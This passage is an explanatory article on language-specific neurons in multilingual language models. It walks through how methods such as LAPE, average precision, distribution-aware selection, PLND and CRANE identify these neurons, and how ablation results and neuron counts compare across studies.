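# Language-specific neurons and shared meaning in multilingual language models

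## What is a language-specific neuron?

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that handles many languages with one set of weights. Language-specific neurons are units in that network that respond mainly to text in one language or a few. They make up a small share of the network, but switching off the neurons for one language can seriously impair the model's command of it. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, studied Llama 2, a family of mostly English models from Meta, and identified the 1% of neurons whose activity differed most between languages. This was about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in the 70-billion-parameter version. When the neurons for Simplified Chinese were switched off, the model answered a Simplified Chinese question about climbing Everest with a mix of Traditional characters and stray English.

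### From a French sentence to the next word

Take the sentence *Le chat dort sur le canapé* ("The cat is sleeping on the sofa"), and suppose that a model has the first five words as input and has to predict the sixth. Most current language models do this with a decoder-only transformer, an architecture that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out part by part. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list (*canapé* may well come out as two or three). The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. This vector is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language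 Models* (2026) gives the update in one line:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of the layer's two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. For instance, it can give the second *le* information from earlier positions that the subject is a cat and the verb is sleeping. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, through a wide hidden layer. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

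A good prediction here depends on two kinds of knowledge. That cats sleep on furniture is true in any language, but the masculine gender of the noun after *le* and the spelling *canapé* matter only in French. Tang and colleagues use this division to posit language-agnostic regions of the model for general knowledge and language-specific regions for vocabulary, grammar and idiom, by analogy with areas of the human brain such as Broca's and Wernicke's. The analogy suggests where to look, though it proves nothing about transformers. They searched the hidden layer of the feed-forward block.

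### The neuron

Each hidden unit of that block is a neuron. In most recent models the neurons are gated, which means that each one multiplies two quantities together:

$$a_j = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate},j}\cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{in},j}\cdot x), \qquad \text{FFN}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,w_{\text{out},j}$$

The input $x$ is the residual-stream vector at one position, rescaled to a standard size. The vectors $w_{\text{gate},j}$ and $w_{\text{in},j}$ are neuron $j$'s learned input weights, and each dot product is large when $x$ points in the direction of the weights. SiLU, also called Swish, is the function $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. The result $a_j$ is the neuron's activation. The block multiplies each neuron's activation by a third learned vector, $w_{\text{out},j}$, and outputs the sum of these products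 over all $m$ neurons in the layer. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons in each of 32 layers, about 352,000 in all.

An idealised French neuron would have gate weights that match the direction the residual stream takes in French text, and an output vector that raises the scores of French tokens. Real neurons are messier, partly because their activations can be positive or negative. If the gate product is 3 and the other product is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the other product is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress this point in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. A gate product of −1 gives a SiLU value of −0.27, which is small but not zero, so "the neuron fires" needs a definition. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active when its SiLU value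 is above zero, regardless of the other product.

Papers also define "neuron" more or less broadly. Ferrando and colleagues use it only for values that come out of the non-linear function and call everything else a "unit" or "dimension", which is the safer usage. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, count any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, report 1,359,872 neurons for the same Llama 2 7B, which is exactly the total number of outputs from the seven weight matrices in each of its 32 layers. Percentages from these papers therefore have different denominators.

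### One model, many languages

Developers do not have to give such a model translations. The training data mixes documents in different languages, most of them each written in a single language. Training adjusts the same weights to make the true next token more probable, whatever its language.

People were surprised at first that this produces anything shared between languages. The early test case was Google's multilingual BERT, an encoder, which is an older type of model that fills in missing words in a sentence rather than continuing it. Google trained it on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, without marking the language of each text and without any incentive to represent translations alike. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, trained the model further to label parts of speech in Urdu and then tested it on Hindi. It labelled 91% of the words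 correctly, although Urdu uses the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari, so the two share practically no written words. The spoken languages are very close, however, which makes this a favourable pair. After the same training in English, the model labelled only 49% of words correctly in Japanese, which puts the verb at the end.

Pires and colleagues suggest that the cause may be tokens that occur in every language, such as numbers and web addresses. The model has one vector for each of these tokens, whatever the language, and this may pull the words around them towards a common region, and then the neighbours of those words. A large corpus is also never entirely free of translations. Kojima and colleagues got BLOOM, a multilingual model, to write German and Japanese, although neither is on its list of training languages. They suspect that its training data contained small amounts of both,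 perhaps in documents that pair an English text with its translation.

Languages with a lot of usable text are called high-resource, and those with little are called low-resource. There is no agreed boundary between the two, and a language that is high-resource in general can still make up little of a given model's training data. French is high-resource by any ordinary measure, but it makes up 0.2% of Llama 2's training data, compared with 89.7% for English and 12.9% for French in BLOOM, according to figures that Kojima and colleagues collected.

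### Ablation, steering and the size of the damage

Ablation means setting a component's output to zero or some reference value to see what the model loses. For a neuron this is simple, because the block's output is a sum and zeroing $a_j$ removes one term. But if a neuron's activation is normally far from zero, zeroing it puts the model in a state that was rare in training, which may itself cause some of the damage. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead replaces the activation with the neuron's average over the other languages, which comes closer to testing what would happen if the neuron behaved as though the text were not French. As a further safeguard, researchers can ablate the same number of randomly chosen neurons and compare the results.

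Steering is the opposite intervention. It changes the model's output by setting or adding to internal activations while the model runs. Kojima and colleagues fix a group of neurons at their median values on texts in the target language, then check which language the model writes. If it writes in the target language, this shows that the neurons can cause that output, but not that the model depends on them, since it may have other ways to produce the language.

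Most ablation studies express damage through the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average surprise of the model at the true next token:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{NLL}}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The NLL is measured in nats, and lower is better. Suppose the model gives the four tokens of a French phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The NLL is then 1.39 nats and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. If an ablation halves each probability, the NLL rises by 0.69 to 2.08 and the perplexity doubles to 8.

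A rise of $\Delta$ nats in NLL multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta}$, so a rise that looks modest can be a large effect. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, zeroed the 2% of neurons most selective for each of English, Spanish, Chinese and program code in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Average NLL on the targeted text was 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats higher in the three models than after zeroing equally many random neurons, which makes perplexity about 6, 9 and 29 times as high. Differences in perplexity mean little without the starting point. Going from 5 to 7 is a rise of 0.34 nats, while going from 50 to 52 is a rise of 0.04. Because tokenizers cut some languages into shorter pieces than others, NLL per token is a fair measure of change within one language but a poor way to rank languages against each other.

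### What "specific" can mean

The term "language-specific neuron" implies more than most experiments show. It can mean that a neuron fires more for one language than for others, that the model's performance in that language depends on the neuron, or, most strongly, that no other language or task uses it. These are separate empirical claims, and evidence for the first does not settle the other two.

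A neuron's activity is the easiest property to measure. *Agaram 2.5B* (October 2026), a technical report on a model built for Tamil, calls a neuron selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations fall in Tamil-script passages, which made up half of the test corpus. By this criterion, 44% of the model's active neurons are selective, compared with 14% in each of three Gemma models from Google and 2.5% in an untrained Gemma model with random weights. The report warns that the count does not measure knowledge or exclusive use of a neuron by one language.

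Testing the other two claims requires intervening on the neurons. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) compared two ways of choosing "Vietnamese" neurons in Llama 2 7B. One was LAPE, Tang and colleagues' activity-based score, which is low when a neuron fires for only one or a few languages. The other was their own method, which traces the model's output back to the neurons that contributed to it. They zeroed each set, and a random set of the same size, and gave the model multiple-choice tests in three languages.

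| Neurons set to zero | English test (% correct) | Chinese test (% correct) | Vietnamese test (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| "Vietnamese" by activity (LAPE) | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| "Vietnamese" by contribution (CRANE) | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

Zeroing the neurons that fired most selectively for Vietnamese raised the Vietnamese score on this test by a point. Zeroing the contribution-based set lowered it to the level of guessing, which is 25% with four options, but also lowered the English score by more than ten points. Le and Li call such neurons "language-selective but non-exclusive", which fits because scores fell in every language tested, with the largest drop in Vietnamese.

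Neurons selected by their activity can still affect a model's output. When Tang and colleagues ablated their Vietnamese set in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average score GPT-4 gave the model's Vietnamese answers fell from 3.70 to 2.74 out of 10. Writing in a language is a different task from picking an option in a reading test, and the models also differ in size. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ablated Chinese-selective and English-selective neurons in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese set hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but in 12 of them ablating the English set did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. Even on the same test, which language could be localised, and how cleanly, depended on how the analyst defined importance.

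Read cautiously, the term means a neuron that some detection method assigns to one or a few languages. The neuron may do other things too. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* found that 93% of the neurons it tied to Chinese were tied to a group of languages, most often Chinese and Japanese. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports many language-specific neurons, some with quite narrow roles such as Arabic grammatical forms in religious or formal text, but no neuron that controls the output language by itself.

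### From shared neurons to specific ones

Researchers were late to study language-specific neurons because for several years they focused on explaining what multilingual models share across languages. Alongside work by Pires and colleagues, Wu and Dredze's *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (2019) tested multilingual BERT's transfer between languages on five tasks and 39 languages. It was already clear that the model also kept some language-specific information, as *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) notes in its summary of the field, but studies of individual units mostly looked for those shared across languages.

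The largest such search was *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022), which covered 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories, such as number, case and tense. It found the 50 "neurons" that best revealed each category in each language, and compared the lists between languages. These neurons are dimensions of the model's last-layer output, not feed-forward units. On average, about 20% of the 50 coincided. Two random picks of 50 from multilingual BERT's 768 dimensions would share about 6.5%, so the overlap is above chance but far from complete. It was greater between related languages and for languages with more training data. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that models which generate text word by word also share neurons for grammatical agreement across languages.

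In three papers from early 2024, Tang, Kojima, Zhao and their respective colleagues turned to the neurons that languages do not share. One reason was the spread of decoder models. Kojima and colleagues argue that an encoder can abstract away from the words it receives, but a decoder must return to a particular language to produce output, so language-specific processing should matter more in decoders. Tang's and Zhao's groups each devised a new detection method, while Kojima's adapted an earlier one designed to find neurons for particular word-level concepts. All three groups reported that disabling or forcing a small set of units markedly affected one language.

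These findings leave two questions open. The first is how language-specific and shared parts coexist in the same network, when processing a French sentence requires both at nearly every word. The second is whether competition for capacity explains the curse of multilinguality, the fall in per-language performance when developers add more languages to a model of fixed size. This is the usual explanation. Stańczak and colleagues found that the larger of two otherwise similar models shared fewer neurons between languages, and they conjecture that a small model has to reuse what it learns because it lacks the capacity to do otherwise. If capacity is that scarce, languages might also interfere with each other.

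## How are language-specific neurons found?

Every detection method runs text in several languages through a model, gives each neuron a score, and keeps the neurons with scores beyond a cut-off. Depending on the method, the score measures a neuron's activity, its effect on the output of its own layer, or its contribution to the model's final prediction.

| Method | What the score measures | Units it keeps |
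|---|---|---|
| LAPE | Activity: how unevenly a neuron's firing is spread over languages | The lowest 1%, if they fire often enough |
| Average precision | Activity: how well a neuron's output separates one language from the rest | The top 1,000 and bottom 1,000 per language |
| Distribution-aware selection | Activity: how much a neuron's values in different languages overlap | Those with an overlap of about 0.4 or less |
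| PLND | Effect on a layer: how much its output changes without the unit | Those above a threshold on every document |
| CRANE | Contribution to the output: how concentrated it is in a few texts | Those above a threshold, which ablation then tests |

### Firing rates and LAPE

Tang and colleagues collected 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages: English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. For each neuron $j$ and language $k$ they measured the firing rate, which is the share of tokens at which the neuron's SiLU value is above zero:

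$$p_j^k = P\big(\text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate},j}\cdot x) > 0 \,\big|\, \text{language } k\big)$$

They then divide each neuron's rates by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and take the entropy of the result:

$$\tilde p_j^{\,k} = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_{k'} p_j^{k'}}, \qquad \text{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k \tilde p_j^{\,k} \ln \tilde p_j^{\,k}$$

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. It is zero if the neuron fires for only one language and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the neuron fires equally often for all of them.

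Take a neuron that fires on 60% of French tokens and on 5% of tokens in each of English, Chinese and Vietnamese. The four rates add up to 0.75, so the shares are 0.80 for French and 0.0667 for each of the others. The score is

$$-0.80\ln 0.80 \;-\; 3\times 0.0667\ln 0.0667 \;\approx\; 0.18 + 0.54 \;=\; 0.72 \text{ nats},$$

compared with a maximum of $\ln 4 = 1.39$. A neuron that fires at 60% in two of the languages and 5% in the other two scores 0.96. This is still well below the maximum, and Tang and colleagues accept neurons that favour two languages as well as one.

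They keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, but count a neuron as belonging to a language only if its firing rate in that language exceeds the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this threshold is 0.515, so the example neuron belongs only to French. A neuron that exceeds the threshold in both Chinese and Japanese would belong to both.

The second condition is necessary because normalisation discards the size of the rates. Suppose another neuron fires on 6% of French tokens and 0.5% of tokens in each of the other three languages. Its shares are again 0.80 and 0.0667, and its score is again 0.72, but its highest rate is only 0.06, far below 0.515, so the threshold excludes it. The threshold reflects a decision to exclude neurons with little activity. Sampling noise is not the reason, since 0.5% of 100 million tokens is still 500,000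 tokens. As a result, LAPE will tend to leave out neurons with narrow functions, such as those for particular Arabic grammatical forms that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes.

A later variant, from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2026), replaces the hard threshold with a sliding one. It subtracts a multiple of the neuron's highest firing rate from its entropy. With the multiple used for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.341, the frequently firing neuron's score in the example improves from 0.72 to 0.52, while the rarely firing neuron's score improves only to 0.70.

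Tang and colleagues also tried other methods. One selected any neuron with a firing rate above 95% in a language, without comparing its rates in other languages. Another applied the entropy formula to average activations instead of firing rates. A third identified weights that changed at unusual rates when the model was trained further in one language. In their ablation tests on Llama 2 7B, LAPE separated the languages most cleanly.

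LAPE misses two kinds of language-specific neurons because it reduces activity to "on" or "off". The first kind is always on, but much more strongly in one language, such as French. Its firing rates are all 100%, so its entropy is the maximum. The second kind fires much less often in one language than in the others. A neuron that fires on 5% of English tokens and 60% of tokens in the other three languages identifies English as reliably as the first example identifies French, but its entropy is 1.19 because its firing is spread almost evenly over three languages.

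### Neurons as classifiers

Kojima and colleagues treat each neuron as a classifier for the target language, based on the strength of its output. They take 500 texts in each of six languages from a paraphrase dataset and a translation dataset. To score neurons for French, they label the 500 French texts as positive and the other 2,500 as negative. For each neuron, they average its output over all the tokens of each text and rank the 3,000 texts from the highest average to the lowest.

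The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of texts above some cut-off that are French, and recall is the share of all French texts that lie above it. In terms of the ranking, average precision is approximately

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{r\,:\,\text{text } r \text{ is French}} \frac{\text{number of French texts among the first } r}{r}$$

A neuron that ranks every French text above every other text scores 1. If its output is unrelated to whether a text is French, it scores about 0.17, the proportion of French texts in the sample. If it ranks all the French texts last, it scores about 0.09.

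Kojima and colleagues adapted a method that kept only the highest-scoring neurons. They kept the 1,000 with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, reasoning that a neuron whose output is reliably lowest on French text is also closely tied to French. They also replaced the neuron's maximum output over a text's tokens, which suits a search for a particular word, with the average, which favours neurons that respond throughout the text. They left out the input and output layers because these obviously contain language-specific vectors for individual words and characters.

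Average precision depends only on the order of the texts, so it covers both gaps in LAPE. A neuron that is always on but strongest in French scores close to 1, and a neuron whose activation drops for French scores close to 0.09. But average precision handles shared neurons poorly. If a neuron responds equally strongly to Chinese and Japanese and weakly to everything else, half the texts at the top of its ranking are in the wrong language, whichever of the two is the target. It scores about 0.5 for each, and a thousand neurons with more extreme scores can easily displace it from the list. Because the list length is fixed, every language also gets exactly 2,000 neurons, so the method cannot show that a model devotes more neurons to one language than to another.

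### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* was published in September 2026 and keeps the full range of activation values. For each neuron and each of the seven languages that Tang and colleagues used, it builds a histogram of the SiLU value over 100,000 Wikipedia tokens. It then compares every pair of languages by the area their two distributions share, called the overlap coefficient:

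$$S_j[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p_j^k(v),\,p_j^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

Here $p_j^k(v)$ is the probability density of the value $v$ in language $k$, not a firing rate as before. The coefficient is 1 if the neuron's values have the same distribution in both languages and 0 if its values in one never occur in the other.

The next step divides the languages into two groups, $A$ and the rest. Of all possible divisions, the method picks the one for which the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. It takes the smaller group to be the neuron's languages, and it keeps the neuron if that largest overlap is no more than a threshold $\tau$:

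$$\max_{k\in A,\;k'\notin A} S_j[k,k'] \le \tau$$

The threshold is the 1st percentile of the overlaps across all neurons, which is 0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron is single-language if the smaller group contains one language and multi-language if it contains several.

Suppose we sort the positive values of the always-on neuron from earlier into weak, medium and strong, and find that 10% of its values on French text are weak, 20% medium and 70% strong, while in English, Chinese and Vietnamese the proportions are 70%, 20% and 10%. Its firing rate is 100% in all four languages, so its LAPE score is 1.39, the worst possible. The overlap between French and each of the others is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.40. The other three languages overlap completely with each other, so any division that separates them has a largest overlap of 1. The best division therefore puts French on its own, and with a largest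 overlap of 0.40, the neuron just qualifies as a French neuron.

The paper sorts the single-language neurons it finds into four patterns. In two of them, the target language is the only one with positive values or the only one with negative values. In the other two, all languages are positive or all are negative, and the target language differs in the size of its values. LAPE is suited only to the pattern in which the target language alone is positive.

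The difference is greatest for English. In three models, between 63% and 72% of the single-language English neurons had a negative average value on English text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the English neurons averaged 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. Many of them could equally be called non-English neurons. The method assigns them to English because English is alone in the smaller group, whether or not the neurons are more active on English text.

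Like LAPE, the distribution-aware method uses the SiLU value, which is one of the two factors multiplied to give a neuron's activation. The choice matters more for LAPE, which counts how often that value is positive. In Llama 3.1 8B, the SiLU value is positive about 25% of the time on average, and the rate varies with the language. The full activation is positive about 50% of the time whatever the language, so if Tang and colleagues had counted positive activations instead, nearly every neuron would have had close to the maximum entropy. The distribution-aware method also works on the full activation, which is what the neuron passes on, but the neurons it finds that way are less selective.

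### Removing a unit from its layer

A neuron can be highly active and still do little, for instance because its output vector is short. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing it. Their method is called parallel language-specific neuron detection (PLND), and they apply it to rows and columns of the weight matrices in both the attention and feed-forward blocks. The importance of a unit $N$ in layer $i$ for a document $c$ is the distance between the layer's output with the unit and without it:

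$$\text{Imp}(N\,|\,c) = \big\lVert T_i^{\setminus N}(h_i) - T_i(h_i)\big\rVert_2$$

In this formula, $h_i$ is the input to the layer, $T_i$ is the layer's computation, and $T_i^{\setminus N}$ is the same computation with the unit's weights set to zero. A unit counts as specific to a language if its importance is at least some threshold $\epsilon$ on every document in a collection of web text in that language.

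Removing units one at a time would be very slow, and it is unnecessary for the feed-forward block. Removing neuron $j$ takes one term out of the block's sum, so it changes the block's output at a given token position by exactly $a_j w_{\text{out},j}$. The size of this change is $|a_j|\cdot\lVert w_{\text{out},j}\rVert$, which can be computed for all neurons from a single run of the model. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and an output vector of length 4 is therefore as important as one with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 1.

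The effect of removing an entry is harder to measure in attention. Attention weights determine how much each position draws on every other position, and they come from comparing two vectors, a query and a key, entry by entry. To estimate the effect of removing one entry, Zhao and colleagues subtract its part of the comparison, apply the softmax again and measure how much the attention weights change. This only approximates the change in the layer's output, but they argue that larger changes in the weights tend to go with larger changes in the output.

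The formula doesn't compare languages, so a unit that is essential for all text will pass the test for French, Chinese and Russian. Zhao and colleagues checked the overlap afterwards and found that the units on every language's list made up 0.02% of all units in Mistral 7B. They argue that even these are language-specific rather than general-purpose, because sparing them in an ablation barely reduced the damage. But this mainly shows that the units cause little of the damage, and is weak evidence that they are specific to language.

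The result also depends on the size of the collection. A unit must matter on *every* document, so each extra document can remove units from the list but never add any. Zhao and colleagues used 20,000 to 50,000 texts for most languages and 180,000 for English, to cover most of each language's vocabulary. At the same $\epsilon$, this makes the test stricter for English.

### Tracing the prediction back

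A large change in one layer's output may still have no effect on the prediction if later layers ignore it or cancel it out. The method of Le and Li, CRANE, starts from the prediction instead. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that takes the score of the model's output and divides it among the units that produced it, then divides their shares among the units before them, and so on back through the network. The total stays the same at every step:

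$$\sum R^{(l)} = \sum R^{(l-1)}$$

If a feed-forward block with three neurons receives 4 units of relevance, the neurons might get shares of +5, −2 and +1. The negative share means that the neuron worked against the prediction. A very active neuron gets a share near zero if it made no difference to the score. Adding up a neuron's shares over all the tokens in a text gives one relevance value for that text, and repeating this for many texts in each language gives a distribution of the neuron's values for each language.

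CRANE then summarises each distribution by its kurtosis, a measure of how much of the spread comes from a few extreme values:

$$\text{kurtosis}(R_n) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R_n-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}$$

$R_n$ is the relevance of neuron $n$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one Vietnamese text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98, while one with a relevance of 1 on half the texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. Le and Li expect the neurons that a language needs to have more concentrated distributions in that language. They normalise the scores within each layer and keep neurons above a fixed threshold, which they set to 1 in the comparison they plot.

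Using kurtosis seems to me the least convincing step. It ignores the size of a neuron's contribution, so multiplying every relevance value by a thousand would leave the kurtosis unchanged. It also favours neurons that matter on a few texts over neurons that matter on most of them, although a neuron for common Vietnamese grammar ought to matter on most Vietnamese texts. Le and Li say that kurtosis only nominates candidates and that other statistics might work as well. The comparison with other languages is also somewhat ambiguous. They describe ranking neurons by how much more concentrated their relevance is in the target language, but their printed algorithm applies the cut-off only to the target language's score.

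The real test in CRANE is the final step, which sets the candidates to zero and measures the damage. Le and Li summarise it with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two ratios:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{target}} + \Delta_{\text{worst other}}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\text{original score}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is a fall in test score, and "worst other" is the non-target language that lost the most. For the Vietnamese neurons in the previous section's table, the Vietnamese score fell by 14.9 points from 37.2, and the English score fell by 10.6. Precision is therefore 0.58, recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.47. This F1 is high for a multiple-choice test, because even a set of neurons that reduced the Vietnamese score to the 25% expected from guessing and left the other languages' scores unchanged would get only 0.49.

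### The choice of languages

Whether a neuron looks specific to a language often depends on which other languages are in the sample. Suppose the earlier neuron with a LAPE score of 0.72 favours Chinese, and Japanese is added to the comparison. If the neuron also fires on 60% of Japanese tokens, its score rises to 1.09, out of a new maximum of 1.61, even though the model has not changed. Its average precision for Chinese would fall from nearly 1 to about 0.5, and the distribution-aware method would reclassify it from single-language to multi-language. The choice of languages can also affect comparisons between models. Tang and colleagues left Japanese out when they analysed BLOOM, because BLOOM's developers had not trained it on Japanese.

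A neuron labelled as language-specific can also be responding to script rather than language. Of the seven languages in the LAPE and distribution-aware studies, five use the Latin alphabet, and the other two are Chinese and Japanese. A neuron that only distinguished Latin from non-Latin script would therefore be labelled as a Chinese and Japanese neuron. Both papers attribute the many neurons these two languages share to the characters they have in common. That is plausible, but a sample that also included languages such as Russian, Arabic and Korean would test this explanation much better.

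Subject matter is another possible confounder, since Wikipedias in different languages cover topics in different proportions. A neuron that responds to a topic common in one Wikipedia could look like a neuron for that language. This is less of a problem for Kojima and colleagues, because both of their datasets contain similar material in every language.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, point out that LAPE depends on the set of languages. They ran it on the original seven languages and on English plus nine Indian languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Tamil and Bengali. Their alternative scores each language separately by counting how often a neuron's activation exceeds a 90th-percentile value, rather than zero. It then selects the same number of top-ranked neurons for each language.

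As printed, their formula sets the cut-off at the 90th percentile of the neuron's own activations in the language being scored. By definition, a neuron exceeds this value about 10% of the time, so all neurons would get nearly the same score. The accompanying text refers instead to the "overall activation distribution". If this means a cut-off shared by many neurons, the ranking would be meaningful, but a neuron that is very active in every language would still rank highly for all of them. Methods that don't compare languages, including PLND, don't depend on which languages are chosen, but they also provide no evidence that a neuron is specific to any of them.

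### Disagreement between methods

Mondal and colleagues report that LAPE and their percentile method picked "largely disjoint" sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo (12B). They base this on how the percentile method's neurons are distributed across layers, and do not report how many neurons the two sets share. The doubts about the percentile formula make this result hard to interpret. It may show that language-specific neurons are hard to identify, or only that one of the two methods does not select for them.

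There are firmer figures for LAPE and the distribution-aware method, which use the same languages and the same SiLU values.

| Model | LAPE neurons | Distribution-aware single-language neurons | In both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,587 | 2,972 | 989 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 3,962 | 2,254 | 749 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons selected by both methods make up 22% of LAPE's selection and 33% of the other method's, so most of the neurons in each selection are missing from the other. The overlap is still about 33 times what chance would give, since two random selections of these sizes from the model's 458,752 neurons would share about 30. The two methods are clearly detecting something in common, and ablating the shared neurons also had the most selective effects.

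Some of this disagreement comes from how each method defines a language-specific neuron. LAPE assigns 715 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to Chinese, while the distribution-aware method assigns only 27 to Chinese alone, because it classifies most of the rest as multi-language neurons. For English, LAPE finds 61 neurons and the distribution-aware method finds 188, many of which LAPE misses because their activity drops on English text.

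The amount of sharing between languages also varies with the method. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons in Llama 2 70B were the same. Kojima and colleagues found only 27 in common out of 2,000 for each language in XGLM, a small multilingual model from Meta. The models and the units counted differ greatly, but some of the gap comes from the scores themselves, because LAPE can still select a neuron that responds to two languages, while average precision lowers the score of such a neuron.

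Even within one method, the measure used to compare two distributions can change which neurons are identified. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tests alternatives to the overlap coefficient. Three measures that also range from 0 to 1 gave almost the same neurons as the overlap coefficient, with 92% to 99% of the combined set in common. With the Wasserstein distance, which grows with the size of the activations, the figure fell to 47%, because this measure tends to select neurons whose values vary a lot.

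None of these papers runs all five methods on one model, so it is unknown how closely PLND and CRANE would agree with the others. Some methods measure a neuron's activity, others its effect on a layer or its contribution to the output, so there is no reason to expect close agreement. A count of "French neurons" is therefore meaningful only together with the method, threshold and list of languages used to produce it.

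## How many are there, and in which layers?

In published studies, language-specific neurons make up about 0.1% to just over 1% of a model. These figures are poor estimates of how much of a model is specialised, because most follow from a cut-off the researchers chose, and because the studies count different units.

| Study | Model | Units in the model | Share kept | What determines the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
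| Tang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | About 352,000 neurons | 1%, for seven languages together | A cut-off chosen in advance |
| Kojima and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 1,359,872 outputs of weight matrices | 0.15% per language | A fixed list of 2,000 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B | All rows and columns of weight matrices | About 0.13% | A threshold on each unit's effect |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Three models, 1.5B to 7B | 229,376 to 458,752 neurons | 0.65% to 1.14% | A threshold on each neuron's share of activity |
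| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* | Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 neurons | 0.79% | A threshold on overlap |

LAPE selects 1% of the neurons in Llama 2 7B, or about 3,500. Kojima and colleagues count more units in the same model, so those 3,500 would be only 0.26% of their total. They select 2,000 units per language, which is 0.15% of Llama 2 7B but 0.9% of the 221,184 units in the smallest XGLM model. The smaller model looks six times as specialised only because they select the same number of units in both.

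The figure from Armstrong and colleagues comes closest to a measurement, because their method doesn't fix the number of neurons in advance. They take each neuron's average absolute activation on English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, and divide each average by the sum of the four. A neuron equally active on all four has a share of 25% in each, and they count neurons with a share above 60% in any one. When they divided the text by academic subject instead, none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models passed 60%, so neurons don't easily cross this threshold by chance. But the result depends on which languages are included, as it does with LAPE. Adding Portuguese would lower the Spanish share of any neuron active for both. The count also includes neurons selective for code, which most other studies leave out.

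### Counts per language

In Llama 2 70B, Tang and colleagues found 836 neurons for English and between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the other six languages. They selected only about 23,000 neurons using LAPE, but these counts add up to about 34,500 because a neuron is counted once for each language it belongs to. On average, each neuron belongs to 1.5 languages.

They speculate that English needs fewer neurons because it dominates Llama 2's training data. Their counts for BLOOM 7B partly fit this. English, with 34% of the data, has the fewest neurons (445), and Indonesian, with 1.4%, has by far the most (2,823). But Vietnamese, with 3%, has 551 neurons, fewer than Chinese, French or Spanish, each of which has at least four times as much data. In Llama 2, the six smaller languages have nearly equal counts, even though their amounts of data differ by a factor of five.

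The English count is low partly because LAPE misses neurons whose activity drops on English text. Four sets of counts for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the results depend on the method. One set comes from *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025), which ran LAPE on 21 languages.

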